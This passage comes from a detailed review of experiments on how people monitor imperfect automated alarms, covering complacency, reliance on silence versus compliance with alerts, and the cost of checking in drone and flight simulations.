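| 87.5% | 2 | 46% | 93.3% | 1.1 |
| 93.75% | 1 | 33% | 95.8% | 0.7 |

With the weakest alarm, participants caught 70% of what it missed, close to the 73% that people without an alarm managed. With the best, they caught a third. The second figure rests on only 39 misses across the whole group, of which participants caught about 13, so it could easily be off by a good deal. Taken at face value, participants with the best alarm were less than half as good at finding its misses, and still let fewer than half as many failures through. The proportion of failures that nobody catches is

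**(1 − hit rate) × (1 − share of misses that the person catches)**

Between the weakest and the best alarm, the first factor fell to a fifth of its size, while the second slightly more than doubled. The second factor could not have made up for the first here, because even a participant who ignored the gauges completely and answered every alert from the best alarm would have missed one failure per block, against 1.5 for the attentive group with the weakest alarm.

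Onnasch and colleagues partly endorse the verdict that an alarm less than 70% reliable is no help, because participants with the weakest alarm watched the gauges as much as people without one. But that alarm cut the failures that nobody caught from 4.3 to 1.5 per block, and in the last block participants who had it tracked about as well as people without it.

Other experiments used alarms that missed far fewer failures. In Bailey and Scerbo's *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. According to Onnasch and colleagues, participants worked through three sessions of about 100 minutes each, with automation that announced and fixed failures and was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable it was, the fewer of its misses participants detected, and the longer they took.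 Onnasch and colleagues add that a 1996 experiment by Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, on monitoring automation for a single failure, also found poorer detection with a highly reliable system.

If reliability here again means hit rate, the 87% system misses 130 of every 1,000 failures and the 99.7% system misses three. An operator of the first system would have to catch 127 of those 130 misses to do as well as someone who never checked the second. Person and machine together can therefore be much safer even when the operator detects few of the machine's misses, as long as the machine keeps working at its usual level. If its hit rate falls, an operator who has stopped looking is unlikely to catch the additional misses.

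Practice does not seem to solve the problem. Bailey and Scerbo's participants spent about five hours with the system, and Onnasch and colleagues report that this time had no effect. However, Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, which Scerbo directed and which apparently covers the same two studies, reports that monitoring of highly reliable systems kept declining as people gained experience. Participants who trusted the automation more also monitored it less well, and monitoring was worse when the monitoring tasks were harder.

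### Steady and changing reliability

The best-known early experiment examined how consistent the automation's reliability was as much as how high it was. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes the study, in which 24 adults worked on an earlier version of the same three tasks. When the automation caught a failure, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice. The researchers told participants to focus on flying and fuel, but also to supervise the automation and deal with any failures it missed.

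*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which participants monitored gauges with automation that missed some failures. For half of the participants in the first experiment, the automation's hit rate stayed constant, at either 14 or nine of the 16 failures in each ten-minute block. For the others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. After the fourth block, participants with alternating automation were catching more than 80% of its misses. Those with constant automation caught far fewer throughout, and the difference was significant from the second block on. In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and participants detected the misses very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability.

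Within the steady group, the hit rate made no significant difference, which the 1992 report calls somewhat surprising. People who had seven misses to find in each block did about as well as people who had two. This differs from the pattern in Onnasch's groups and in Bailey and Scerbo's study. But with 24 people divided among four conditions, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, and no one recorded where participants were looking.

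The difference between steady and changing automation is harder to explain by the checking rule. Participants whose automation had a steady hit rate of nine in 16 had seven misses per block to look for, while those with changing automation had an average of four and a half. The first group therefore had more reason to look, yet it caught fewer. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people who meet a device under unchanging conditions form a fixed view of it early and stop questioning it.

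To imitate a complete breakdown, the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes without restoring the original arrangement. Participants who had worked with steady automation improved but still performed worse than the others. An operator who has long relied on silence may need time to start looking again, and measuring joint detection during normal operation does not reveal this.

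### Is it complacency?

Parasuraman and colleagues described their findings as the first empirical evidence of complacency's effects on performance. They took the term from aviation, where the coding manual for NASA's incident reports defined it as self-satisfaction that can lead to poor vigilance because the crew assumes without justification that all is well.

In 2000 the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the phrase "without justification". An operator with three tasks cannot watch the gauges constantly, and even an ideal observer would look at each display only as often as it warranted, missing some failures that came and went between looks. A missed failure therefore shows complacency only if the operator looked less often than the ideal observer would have. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their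 further complaint that the word "complacency" blames the operator for behavior that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design."

Someone who glanced at the engine gauges exactly once every 14 seconds, and always recognized a displaced pointer, would see 71% of failures, about what people without an alarm achieved. The group with the best alarm caught a third of the failures the alarm missed, which corresponds to a glance every 30 seconds. In practice, people glance less regularly and sometimes overlook a displaced pointer, but even someone who checks regularly can detect few failures. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much a glance disrupts the joystick task and how bad it is to overlook a failure.

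Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note a related objection. Researchers who infer complacency only when someone has overlooked an error define it partly by the outcome it is meant to explain. The usual definitions require both monitoring below some normal or optimal rate and a resulting failure, but few experimenters have worked out the optimal rate.

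*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model that rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in the flight simulation, and applies it to earlier data. In the model, the optimal looking pattern is the same at every level of automation reliability. Participants with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, which does not look like growing complacency.

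Oddly, the optimal pattern does not depend on reliability, even though the checking rule makes a glance less valuable as misses become rarer. This would make sense if the ideal observer had to catch every failure, because being sure of seeing a ten-second failure requires looking at least every ten seconds, whether the alarm misses six failures per hour or 30. But an operator who may accept an occasional miss in exchange for better flying should check the gauges less often when the alarm is more reliable. Bailey's declining detection and the model's rising efficiency could then both be true, since an operator who learns that misses are rare and looks less often will detect fewer of them and have more time for other tasks.

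The strongest evidence for complacency doesn't require comparing participants with an ideal observer. In the 1992 report, participants whose automation changed in reliability caught many more of its misses than those whose automation was steady, and their tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse. If that is right, the steady group could have caught more failures at no loss elsewhere, and no sensible weighting of the three tasks would make its performance optimal. The argument is good, but a study of 24 people can easily fail to detect a modest loss in the other tasks. The single-task result is weaker evidence because it shows only that participants were able to see the misses, which Moray and Inagaki had no need to deny.

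Eye-tracking records where operators look, whether or not they miss a failure. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which people who missed the automation's errors had also looked less at its display, so at least part of the problem is where people look. That can't be the whole problem, because two other attempts to solve it by moving the display to the center of the screen failed. A person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, and an eye-tracker records this the same way as any other look.

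Gaze data also do not show how much looking would have been enough. Judging that requires a value for each task, and Onnasch and colleagues told participants only that the three tasks were equally important, whereas Manzey and colleagues rewarded chemical plant participants with points. But the tracking scores offer a partial answer. In the third block, participants with the best alarm had an average tracking error of 129.6, slightly worse than the 124.6 of participants with no alarm, who watched the gauges far more. Looking at the gauges less brought no measurable improvement in tracking. Onnasch and colleagues suspect that the joystick task was so demanding that extra attention could not improve it. If so, looking at the gauges more would have worsened tracking little.

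By that reasoning, the group with the best alarm looked too rarely, but the loss was small. If they had caught 70% of the misses instead of a third, they would have found about one more failure in every half-hour session, but only by working harder throughout. The scores don't include that extra effort. Onnasch and colleagues doubt that people could keep up such intensive monitoring for much longer than the 30 minutes their experiment lasted.

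## Simulated unmanned flights: whether false alarms also weaken reliance on silence

The alert in Onnasch's experiment never came on without an engine failure, so its only errors were misses. Outside the laboratory, false alarms are usually more common than misses, because designers fear misses more and tend to set alarms to go off on weak evidence. According to Meyer's analysis, false alarms give operators a reason to doubt alarms but not silence. Manzey and colleagues saw no sign that false alarms weakened reliance in the chemical plant, but their design could have hidden an effect.

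False alarms have some effect on the NPV because each one takes the place of a correct rejection. If Schuler's detector sounded on 80% of harmless occasions instead of 40%, its NPV at a base rate of 10% would fall from 0.96 to 0.90. But an alarm that never misses has an NPV of 1 however many false alarms it gives. Lowering an alarm's threshold reduces misses as it adds false alarms, and the net effect is normally a higher NPV.

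### Reliance inferred from the other tasks

Much of the evidence comes from a laboratory at the University of Illinois, where participants flew simulated unmanned aircraft. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants steered the aircraft through a series of legs, searched for ground targets and watched four system gauges, with an alarm that sounded when it detected a failure. When the alarm was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent. *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, 2019) reviews a driving study by Sanchez and colleagues that found a similar division. False alarms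 made people drive worse, and misses made them do worse on a second task.

Relying on silence involves no action that an experimenter can see, so Dixon and Wickens had to infer reliance from how well participants did the tasks that compete with the gauges for attention. An operator who doubts the silence will look at the gauges more often, and so should find fewer targets on the ground. Compliance is easier to measure, because a participant who doubts an alarm responds to it late or not at all.

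This inference depends on how well the competing tasks were measured, and the measure here was weak. In a technical report from the same year, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) described the same data as only partly consistent with independence. They wrote that false alarms had seemed to affect reliance too, but that the measures were not sensitive enough to establish it. Participants in the laboratory's earlier studies had also typically encountered only two or three errors of the kind their alarm was prone to.

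### Where pilots looked

Eye-tracking measures where operators look, which otherwise has to be inferred. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded the gaze of 39 student pilots who did the same three tasks, with ten system failures over the session. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and a fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots which way their alarm tended to err.

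The gaze shares in the table come from quiet stretches, when pilots were not inspecting a target. The delays come from busy ones.

| Alarm | Gaze on the gauges | Gaze on the window with ground targets | Delay before looking at the gauges after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 50.0% | 19 s (after the failure itself) |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 58.7% | 4.5 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 56.4% | 16 s |
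| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 45.5% | 4.0 s |

Most of this fits Meyer's prediction. Pilots whose alarm missed failures watched the gauges during silence but turned to them as quickly after an alert as pilots with a perfect alarm. Pilots with many false alarms were almost as slow to look as those with no alarm. The exception is that the false-alarm group also looked at the gauges during silence about twice as much as the group with the perfect alarm. Wickens and colleagues suspect that these pilots distrusted the alarm in general.

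But that group's alarm had also missed a failure. A pilot caught out by that miss had a reason to watch the gauges unrelated to false alarms, and could not know it would be the only miss. Wickens and colleagues also report no statistical test of the difference between the two groups. Their four gaze shares for each group add up to between 104% and 111%, even though the table leaves out the navigation display and the message box. Some looks therefore seem to count towards more than one area, so small differences deserve little weight.

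The false-alarm group still spent 56.4% of its gaze on the window with the ground targets, compared with 58.7% with the perfect alarm. An experimenter who measured only the target search would probably not have noticed that these pilots were watching the gauges more.

### Tracking before anything happens

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the weak measure. They had 32 students do a joystick task, which gave a continuous error score, while monitoring a single gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each trial lasted 30 seconds and began with a new target value and permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. Participants had to work out the limits, read the gauge and press a key if its value went outside them. They did 20 practice trials and then 80 experimental ones, half of which included a failure that began between five and 12 seconds into the trial. A voice announced failures for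 three of the four groups of eight. It was always right for one group and right on 60% of trials for the other two, where its errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other.

The researchers scored tracking only from the start of each trial until a failure or a false alarm occurred. No alarm had sounded in that period, so they attributed any extra tracking error to participants shifting their attention to the gauge during the silence.

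| Voice alarm | Alerts in 80 trials | PPV | NPV | Tracking error before any event | Agreement with correct silences | Time to report an announced failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 131 | – | – |
| Perfect | 40 | 1 | 1 | 98 | 93% | 0.41 s |
| False alarms only | 72 | 0.56 | 1 | 243 | 92% | 1.69 s |
| Misses only | 8 | 1 | 0.56 | 182 | 82% | 0.37 s |

(The technical report's text gives the first two tracking scores the other way round, but that contradicts its own conclusion that the perfect alarm helped.)

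Misses did not reduce compliance, since participants who had experienced 32 of them answered an alert as fast as those with the perfect alarm. Participants whose alarm gave false alerts took about four times as long to answer. They also tracked worse while the alarm was silent, although its silence was never wrong. By the checking rule, they would find nothing by looking at the gauge before an alert, yet they gave up much of their tracking accuracy to do so. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm both compliance and reliance, while misses harm only reliance.

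The agreement rates, however, suggest that false alarms did not make people reject the silence. Participants with the false alarms accepted 92% of correct silences and those with the perfect alarm 93%, though the first figure is based on only eight silent trials per person. The two measures are compatible, because the agreement rates don't record whether a participant looked at the gauge before accepting the silence. If both are right, false alarms led participants to cross-check more and rely blindly less, without changing their final decisions.

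But participants may have looked at the gauge early in a trial to prepare for an alert, not because they doubted the silence. In the false-alarm group, the voice spoke on 72 of the 80 trials, nearly always within 12 seconds, so silence in the first seconds meant only that nothing had happened yet. The alerts were little more accurate than chance. Participants therefore knew that they would probably soon have to judge an alert themselves, against limits that had just changed, and it made sense to work out those limits in advance.

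Dixon and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that participants previewed the gauge in order to decide faster, and doubt it because their decisions were slower. Slower decisions don't rule this out, because people who have to verify every alert will be slower than people who simply obey it, whether or not they prepare. The tracking scores are better evidence against it. Participants with no alarm had to work out the same limits and watch the gauge throughout, yet their tracking error was 131, compared with 243 in the false-alarm group. Preparation can't explain why the false-alarm group did worse than people with no alarm, though it can explain why they did worse than people with a perfect one.

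Interruptions might explain the rest of the gap. The false-alarm group heard the voice 72 times in 40 minutes, compared with eight times for the miss group, and Dixon and colleagues suggest that so many sudden sounds could be disruptive in themselves. Each group had eight people, so some of the gap could also come from chance differences in joystick skill.

### Equally good silence, different alarms

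In all three of these experiments, the two groups compared may have differed in how far they could trust silence or in how much they needed to look ahead. Wiczorek and colleagues removed most of this doubt. They had 60 students search images for a blurred 3, a task that Wiczorek and Meyer later used. Before each image, the system showed a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). For two groups of 15, the cues had an NPV of 0.9, with a PPV of 0.75 in one group and 0.95 in the other. For the other two groups, the PPV was 0.9 and the NPV was 0.75 or 0.95. Half of all images contained the digit, and participants learned after every image whether they had been right.

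Wiczorek and colleagues estimated how much evidence each participant needed before reporting a target (their threshold) in blocks with and without cues, rather than inferring reliance from a second task. They measured reliance as how much a green cue raised the threshold above the person's own level without cues, and compliance as how much a red cue lowered it.

A green cue with an NPV of 0.9 reduces the odds of a target from even to 1 to 9, whatever the PPV. A rational participant would therefore have raised the threshold equally in both groups with that NPV. Participants raised it when the PPV was 0.95 but showed no reliance when it was 0.75. In the opposite test, compliance with red cues was no lower when the NPV was 0.75 than when it was 0.95.

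These results are the best evidence that false alarms weaken reliance, because green cues were exactly as accurate in both groups. The estimates are noisy, though, because a participant's threshold after green cues depends partly on a handful of decisions per block. About 38 of every 100 cues were green with a PPV of 0.75, and about 53 with a PPV of 0.95, but only four or five of the green-cued images contained the digit. This noise can hide a difference between groups but would seldom create one this clear. Wiczorek and colleagues also don't report whether reliance rose with the NPV, so readers can't compare how much false alarms and misses each affected reliance.

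They infer that users who see a green cue consider how likely the system is to detect a threat when there is one. The predictive values don't support this, because they imply that the system with the PPV of 0.75 detected about 92% of targets and the other about 89%. Participants therefore relied less on the system that detected slightly more targets. The system they relied on more gave a higher share of correct cues overall, 92% against 81%.

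### General distrust, noticeable errors and fear of missing something

Participants complied equally with the systems whose NPVs were 0.75 and 0.95, even though those systems also differed in overall accuracy (81% versus 92%). This result doesn't fit the idea that people may form one opinion of an alarm and apply it to everything the alarm does. That idea would, however, explain why participants ignored a good green cue from a system that was often wrong when it showed red.

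A single opinion of the alarm could still explain these results if compliance were harder to disrupt than reliance. Misses might lower trust a little, enough to make people look around during silence but not enough to make them doubt an alarm, while false alarms might lower it enough to reduce both compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues concede for this reason that their results can't rule out a single process. Stronger evidence against one would be a finding that false alarms change only compliance and misses change only reliance.

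In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft and responded to a signaling system. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for the others. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. Each participant used the system at both 90% and 60% reliability, so differences in skill between people mattered less than in Dixon's groups of eight.

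Other experiments have found different patterns. In *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Rice and Hunt (2009) had participants search images for an enemy target after a diagnostic aid gave its recommendation. They concluded that only a theory with several processes could explain the results. In another experiment that Stephen Rice published in 2009, with aerial photographs, false alarms reduced compliance a great deal and reliance somewhat, while misses reduced reliance a great deal and compliance somewhat.

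Rice and Jason McCarley later proposed that false alarms also weaken reliance on silence because people notice them more easily than misses. In their own target-search task, the difference between the effects of false alarms and misses shrank when false alarms no longer appeared as explicit messages. This explanation fits an ordinary silent alarm well, but it fits Wiczorek's experiment less well because every image there came with a colored cue and every error was revealed a moment later. Wiczorek and colleagues respond that people may still pay closer attention when an alarm sounds, which would make its errors seem more vivid. That could be true, but the experiment included no measure of attention to test it.

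They also suggest that because people fear misses, any sign of a poor system, including false alarms, makes them stop trusting an all-clear. By this account, reliance is fragile because of the consequences of a miss rather than anything the operator has noticed about the alarm.

### Whether trust comes into it

All of these accounts involve trust, but few of the experiments asked participants how much they trusted the system. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015) did so in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics*, measuring trust halfway through a session in which 44 people used a signaling system that was 90% or 60% reliable. They then tested whether reliability changed behavior by first changing trust. It did so partly for how often people agreed with the system, but not for how fast they responded. Whether the system erred by misses or by false alarms affected behavior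 without going through trust.

In the experiment with 88 participants, trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance. For the effect of misses on reliance, the statistical evidence favored no mediation. People whose alarm missed events relied on its silence less, but apparently not because they trusted it less. One reason may be that people who find a failure the alarm missed can start checking the gauge more often without changing their opinion of the alarm much.

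The same data also show some sign of the disputed effect. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation that also describes 88 participants in this design, separates trust into three parts: trust in how well a system performs, in how it works and in what its designers meant it to do. Among participants who faced a high risk, false alarms lowered trust, starting with trust in the system's performance, and this lowered reliance. Yet false alarms had no overall effect on reliance. Both findings can be true if something else offset the reduction. For instance, an operator who has stopped hurrying to alarms has more time for the main task and may look like someone who relies on silence.

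### Counting looks instead of lost points

Performance on the other task is a poor measure of reliance on silence because false alarms change it in opposite directions. Wickens and Colcombe explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that a lower alarm threshold produces fewer misses, so operators can concentrate on the other task during silence. It also produces more alarms, which interrupt that task. Their student pilots tracked a target while a display warned of approaching aircraft. In the first experiment, the standard alert made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 encounters. In the second, it made 16 false alarms and four misses, and the pilots complied less with alerts and tracked better.

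That result agrees with Meyer. By those counts, the NPV rose from 0.71 to 0.82 as false alarms increased, so the pilots had good reason to rely more on silence. In Colcombe's dissertation, which Wickens supervised, more false alarms made tracking worse. Neither finding shows what false alarms alone do to reliance. In the first, silence also became more reliable, and in both, the number of interruptions could have affected the score.

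The experiments agree that misses make people rely less on silence and that false alarms make them comply less with alarms. They usually find that misses do not affect compliance. Whether false alarms also weaken reliance remains open, and the results depend heavily on the measure. Gaze, tracking and thresholds showed an effect. In Dixon's experiment, false alarms did not reduce acceptance of correct silences, and Chancey and Handley found no effect on reliance overall.

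The experiment most likely to show whether false alarms weaken reliance on silence would vary the PPV, keep the NPV fixed, and measure the share of silences that people check. The chemical plant already has a button that records every check of a green light. Suppose that 30% of containers were defective and the NPV was 0.93 for everyone, with a PPV of 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for another. Red lights would then appear on about 28% of containers in the first group and 53% in the second. If false alarms make people distrust silence, the second group should check a larger share of its green lights, even though its many red lights leave it less time to do so. Preparation for a coming alert could not explain the difference, because a green light is the final result for its container.

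Manzey and colleagues showed participants the true counts before the experiment. Running the new experiment both with and without those counts would also test whether false alarms weaken reliance on silence because they are noticeable. If the extra checks disappeared once people knew that green lights were equally reliable in both groups, the false alarms had led them to underestimate the green lights. If the checks continued, people were avoiding a risk they already understood.

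## Threat-detection experiments: how reliance changes with practice and information

Participants in the chemical plant experiment knew from the start how often a green light was right, but most operators have to learn this on the job. In a series of experiments at the University of Michigan, participants worked with a fallible threat detector for 100 trials, which the researchers divided into parts to see how behavior changed. Some participants received no figures on the detector's accuracy, and others received them in various forms.

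### The drone task

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, describe the simulation that all of these experiments used. The participant plays the operator of a group of surveillance drones and can see only one of two screens at a time. Switching between them takes half a second. Each ten-second trial begins on the tracking screen, where the participant uses a joystick to keep a randomly drifting green circle on a crosshair. Good tracking earns up to 10 points per trial. The other screen shows four still photographs from the drones, one of which may contain a person, who counts as a threat.

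At the start of a trial, the automated aid either warns of danger or indicates that all is clear. Participants can trust it and keep steering, or switch to the photographs, which always show whether there is a threat. They press a joystick button to report a threat and do nothing if there is none. Correctly doing nothing earns 5 points. Reporting a real threat earns 5 points minus half a point per second taken, and a wrong answer earns none.

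After every trial, the software shows whether the participant's answer was right. Participants who accept a silence without checking therefore still find out if the system missed a threat. Operators outside the laboratory seldom get this feedback, so these experiments show people learning under unusually good conditions.

### Forty-one people over 100 trials

In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang (2023) gave 41 students an aid that was silent on 70 of the 100 trials and missed a threat on 11 of those, so its NPV was 0.84. The students received no figures about its accuracy. The table shows their results over the session.

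| Trials | Average blind reliance | People who relied on more than 90% of silences | People who relied on fewer than 10% | Tracking points | Detection points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.44 | 8 | 9 | 156 | 102 |
| 26–50 | 0.57 | 10 | 6 | 182 | 99 |
| 51–75 | 0.63 | 15 | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 76–100 | 0.65 | 20 | 6 | 202 | 99 |

Participants looked at the photographs less and less, lost about 3 detection points per quarter and gained 46 tracking points. Some of the gain must have come from practice with the joystick, but the share of their time spent on the tracking screen also rose, from 89% at the start to 94% at the end.

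Schuler and Yang point out that most individuals were not probability matching, even though the group's average moved toward the NPV as matching would predict. In the last quarter, 20 people relied on nearly every silence and six on almost none. For the group to average 65%, the other 15 must have relied on between 40% and 58% of silences on average, well below the 84% that matching would require.

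Schuler and Yang conclude that most operators end up either following the automation or discarding it, but "discarding" is probably the wrong word when the automation is silent. The study's count of people who seldom relied blindly combines those who checked the photographs with those who reported a threat without looking. The larger experiment that followed distinguished the two, and nobody in it rejected 90% of silences without looking, so the six people in the last row were almost certainly checking.

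### Five levels of NPV

In Schuler's dissertation experiment, five groups of 25 students completed the same 100 trials. Every group had the detector from the dissertation's worked example, but the share of trials with a threat ranged from 10% to 50% across the groups. As that share rose, the NPV fell from 0.96 to 0.75 and the PPV rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Participants again had no figures and had to judge the aid from the results of each trial.

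| NPV | Blind reliance, first quarter | Blind reliance, last quarter | Silences checked, first quarter | Silences checked, last quarter | People who relied on at least 90% of silences, last quarter | People who checked at least 90%, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 6 | 12 |
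| 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 3 | 7 |

Reliance rose in all five groups during the session, by 11 to 20 percentage points, but the final rates don't rise steadily with NPV. The group at 0.87 relied half as much as the group at 0.82, whose system was wrong more often when it stayed silent.

Schuler suggests that the aid's performance seemed ambiguous to the 0.87 group. The aid's alarms were right 46% of the time for this group, close to half, and participants checked most of the alarms and most of the silences. But alarms in the 0.82 group were right 57% of the time, which is hardly less ambiguous, and that group behaved quite differently. The gap also appeared in the first 25 trials, before anyone could have learned much about the aid. The 0.87 group may by chance have included more students who liked checking, although the gap is large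 for groups of 25. The earlier experiment also counts against an effect of the NPV itself, because its participants had an NPV of 0.84 and reached a final rate of 0.65, like most of the groups here.

Without the 0.87 group, final reliance is roughly level from an NPV of 0.96 down to 0.82 and drops only at 0.75. Schuler's test finds a clear effect of NPV on reliance, but it overstates the evidence for a trend because it treats each person's four quarters as separate observations, so 125 people count as 500.

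One would expect a flat pattern from people who had to learn the NPV from so few errors. Over the whole session, the five groups encountered 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 misses. In one quarter, a participant whose aid had an NPV of 0.92 had about 13 silences, one of them a miss, and a participant whose aid had an NPV of 0.82 had 11 silences, two of them misses. Nobody could reliably tell those two aids apart after 25 trials, or even after 50.

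Reliance in the first quarter was also low in every condition, even where silence was almost always right. The practice session may partly explain this. Du and colleagues gave participants eight practice trials with both tasks, which contained two hits, two misses, two false alarms and two correct rejections, so half of the silences were wrong. They told participants that the practice aid was only an illustration. Schuler's participants also had eight such trials, and if the mix was the same, silence was far less reliable in practice than in the trials that followed.

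### Who changed and who did not

Schuler also counted individuals, because an average doesn't show whether everyone checked some silences or a few people checked nearly all of them. In the first quarter, 12 of the 125 participants relied on at least 90% of silences and 41 checked at least 90%. By the last quarter, 45 relied and 36 checked that consistently. Most of the increase in consistent reliance with practice came from people who had mixed the two responses.

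Someone who checks every silence in this game learns exactly how often the aid is right, but not how well the tracking would go without the checks. People who alternate between checking and relying can compare the two, and the comparison would push them toward relying. This is a guess, since the published counts don't follow individuals from quarter to quarter, but it would explain why the committed checkers were the ones who didn't change their strategy.

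Mixing also became more common as NPV fell. In the last quarter, five of the 25 participants at an NPV of 0.96 were neither committed reliers nor committed checkers, compared with 15 of the 25 at 0.75. A lower NPV therefore seems to have made people undecided more often than it made them committed checkers. Those 15 relied on roughly 45% of their silences, too few to be matching their rate of reliance to the 75% of silences that were correct.

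Trust did not follow the same course. Participants rated their trust in the aid after each trial, and the average did not change significantly over the session. In the 0.92 and 0.87 groups, it fell by about 8 points on a 100-point scale while blind reliance rose by 20 and 16 percentage points, respectively. Each rating covered both the alarms, which were mostly false in these groups, and the silences, which were mostly right, so participants could think poorly of the aid and still have learned not to check when it was silent.

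### What a check cost

Under the checking rule, 5 points were at stake, because catching a threat earned at most 5 points and missing one brought no further penalty. To estimate how many tracking points participants gave up by checking, Schuler compared the average in trials where they looked at the photographs with the average in trials where they did not. The difference over all 12,500 trials was 3.97 points.

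That is a large penalty for an absence that lasted a little under two seconds on average, judging from the share of time spent on each screen. The circle drifts away while nobody is steering it, and because the score depends on squared distances, one large excursion is penalized more than several small ones.

Each check loses 3.97 points, so checking a silence beats accepting it only if more than 79% of silences are wrong (an NPV below about 0.21). At that level, reporting a threat without looking would be better still. Before subtracting those 3.97 points, a check gained about 0.2 points on average at an NPV of 0.96 and 1.25 points at 0.75. Blind reliance was therefore the best choice in all five groups, as Schuler also concludes. In the chemical plant, where checking lost much less relative to the possible gain, the break-even NPV was between 0.71 and 0.89.

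By this calculation, the group at 0.87 wasted the most points. In the last quarter, its members checked about eight of their 12 silences and lost a net of more than 3 points on each check, or about 26 points out of the 272 they earned.

The estimate is weak because participants chose when to check. If poor trackers also checked more, perhaps because they had given up on the joystick, the estimate would overstate how much a check lowers the tracking score. Practice could have the same effect, because people checked more in the early trials, when they were still tracking poorly, but the quarterly averages suggest that this adds only about a tenth of a point. The estimate could also be too low. A participant who looks at the photographs only when the circle is steady on the crosshair loses fewer points than one who looks at a random moment, so 3.97 may understate the loss from a check at a random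 moment. The figure also pools checks of alarms with checks of silences. Confirming a silence usually means searching all four photographs and finding nobody, which probably takes longer than spotting a person.

The data from Du and colleagues allow a second estimate of the points lost per check, this time by comparing the same people using different aids. Each of their 60 participants used a worse aid for 50 trials and a better one for another 50, and half of them started with each. With the better aid, they checked on about 30% of trials instead of 55% and earned 1.1 more tracking points per trial. If the drop in checks explains the entire improvement, each check lowered the tracking score by about 4.4 points. This figure is probably a little high, because the better aid also gave fewer alarms and therefore interrupted participants less.

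The two estimates are close, and the conclusion holds even if they are inexact. In the group whose silent alarms were least reliable, checking during silence would have raised scores only if each check lost participants less than 1.25 points, which is under a third of either estimate. In practice the threshold was even lower, because participants earned only 3.5 points for a threat they found three seconds into the trial. An experimenter could settle the matter by requiring checks on randomly chosen trials and comparing the scores.

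Participants still checked more than a third of silences in the final quarter, even though checking was a poor strategy. Du and colleagues' explanation is that participants said they found the tracking task fairly boring and preferred to look at the photographs, even when that was not the best strategy. The bonus in Schuler's experiment ranged from $2.50 to $10 for the whole session, so a few wasted points cost participants almost nothing. Some of the mixed behavior may also have been sensible. The rule calls for always checking or never checking only if every check loses the same number of points. A person who looked only when the circle was steady was at least choosing the right moments, though at an NPV of 0.96 even those checks were rarely worthwhile.

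Schuler takes the total scores as support for the theoretical best strategy, because the groups at 0.96 and 0.92 had most of the committed reliers and also scored highest. The scoring system is a simpler explanation. Correctly doing nothing earned the full 5 points, while a correct report earned less because points were deducted for the time taken, so groups with fewer threats could earn more regardless of strategy. At a threat rate of 10%, a participant who ignored both the aid and the photographs and never reported anything would have earned about 112 detection points per quarter. The 10% group's average in the last quarter was 111.84. Tracking scores, which would show any benefit of checking less, did not differ significantly between the groups.

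All of these participants were novices with less than an hour's experience. Schuler cites experiments by Julian Sanchez and colleagues, published in 2014, in which people drove a simulated farm vehicle with a collision aid that was right 95.4% of the time. Those participants also adapted over 240 events and performed better with the aid, but people experienced in the work were less inclined to follow an imperfect aid when they could do the task themselves. A trained drone operator might therefore keep checking for longer than a student would.

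### Telling operators the figures

Because people take so long to learn how reliable an aid's silence is, a designer could tell them, but would have to choose which figures to give. Du and colleagues divided 60 participants into three groups of 20. One group received the PPV and NPV, another the overall percentage of correct indications, and the third the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, which is the share of harmless occasions on which the aid stays silent. The researchers explained how to calculate the figures until each participant could work out an example. The values then stayed on the screen throughout the experiment.

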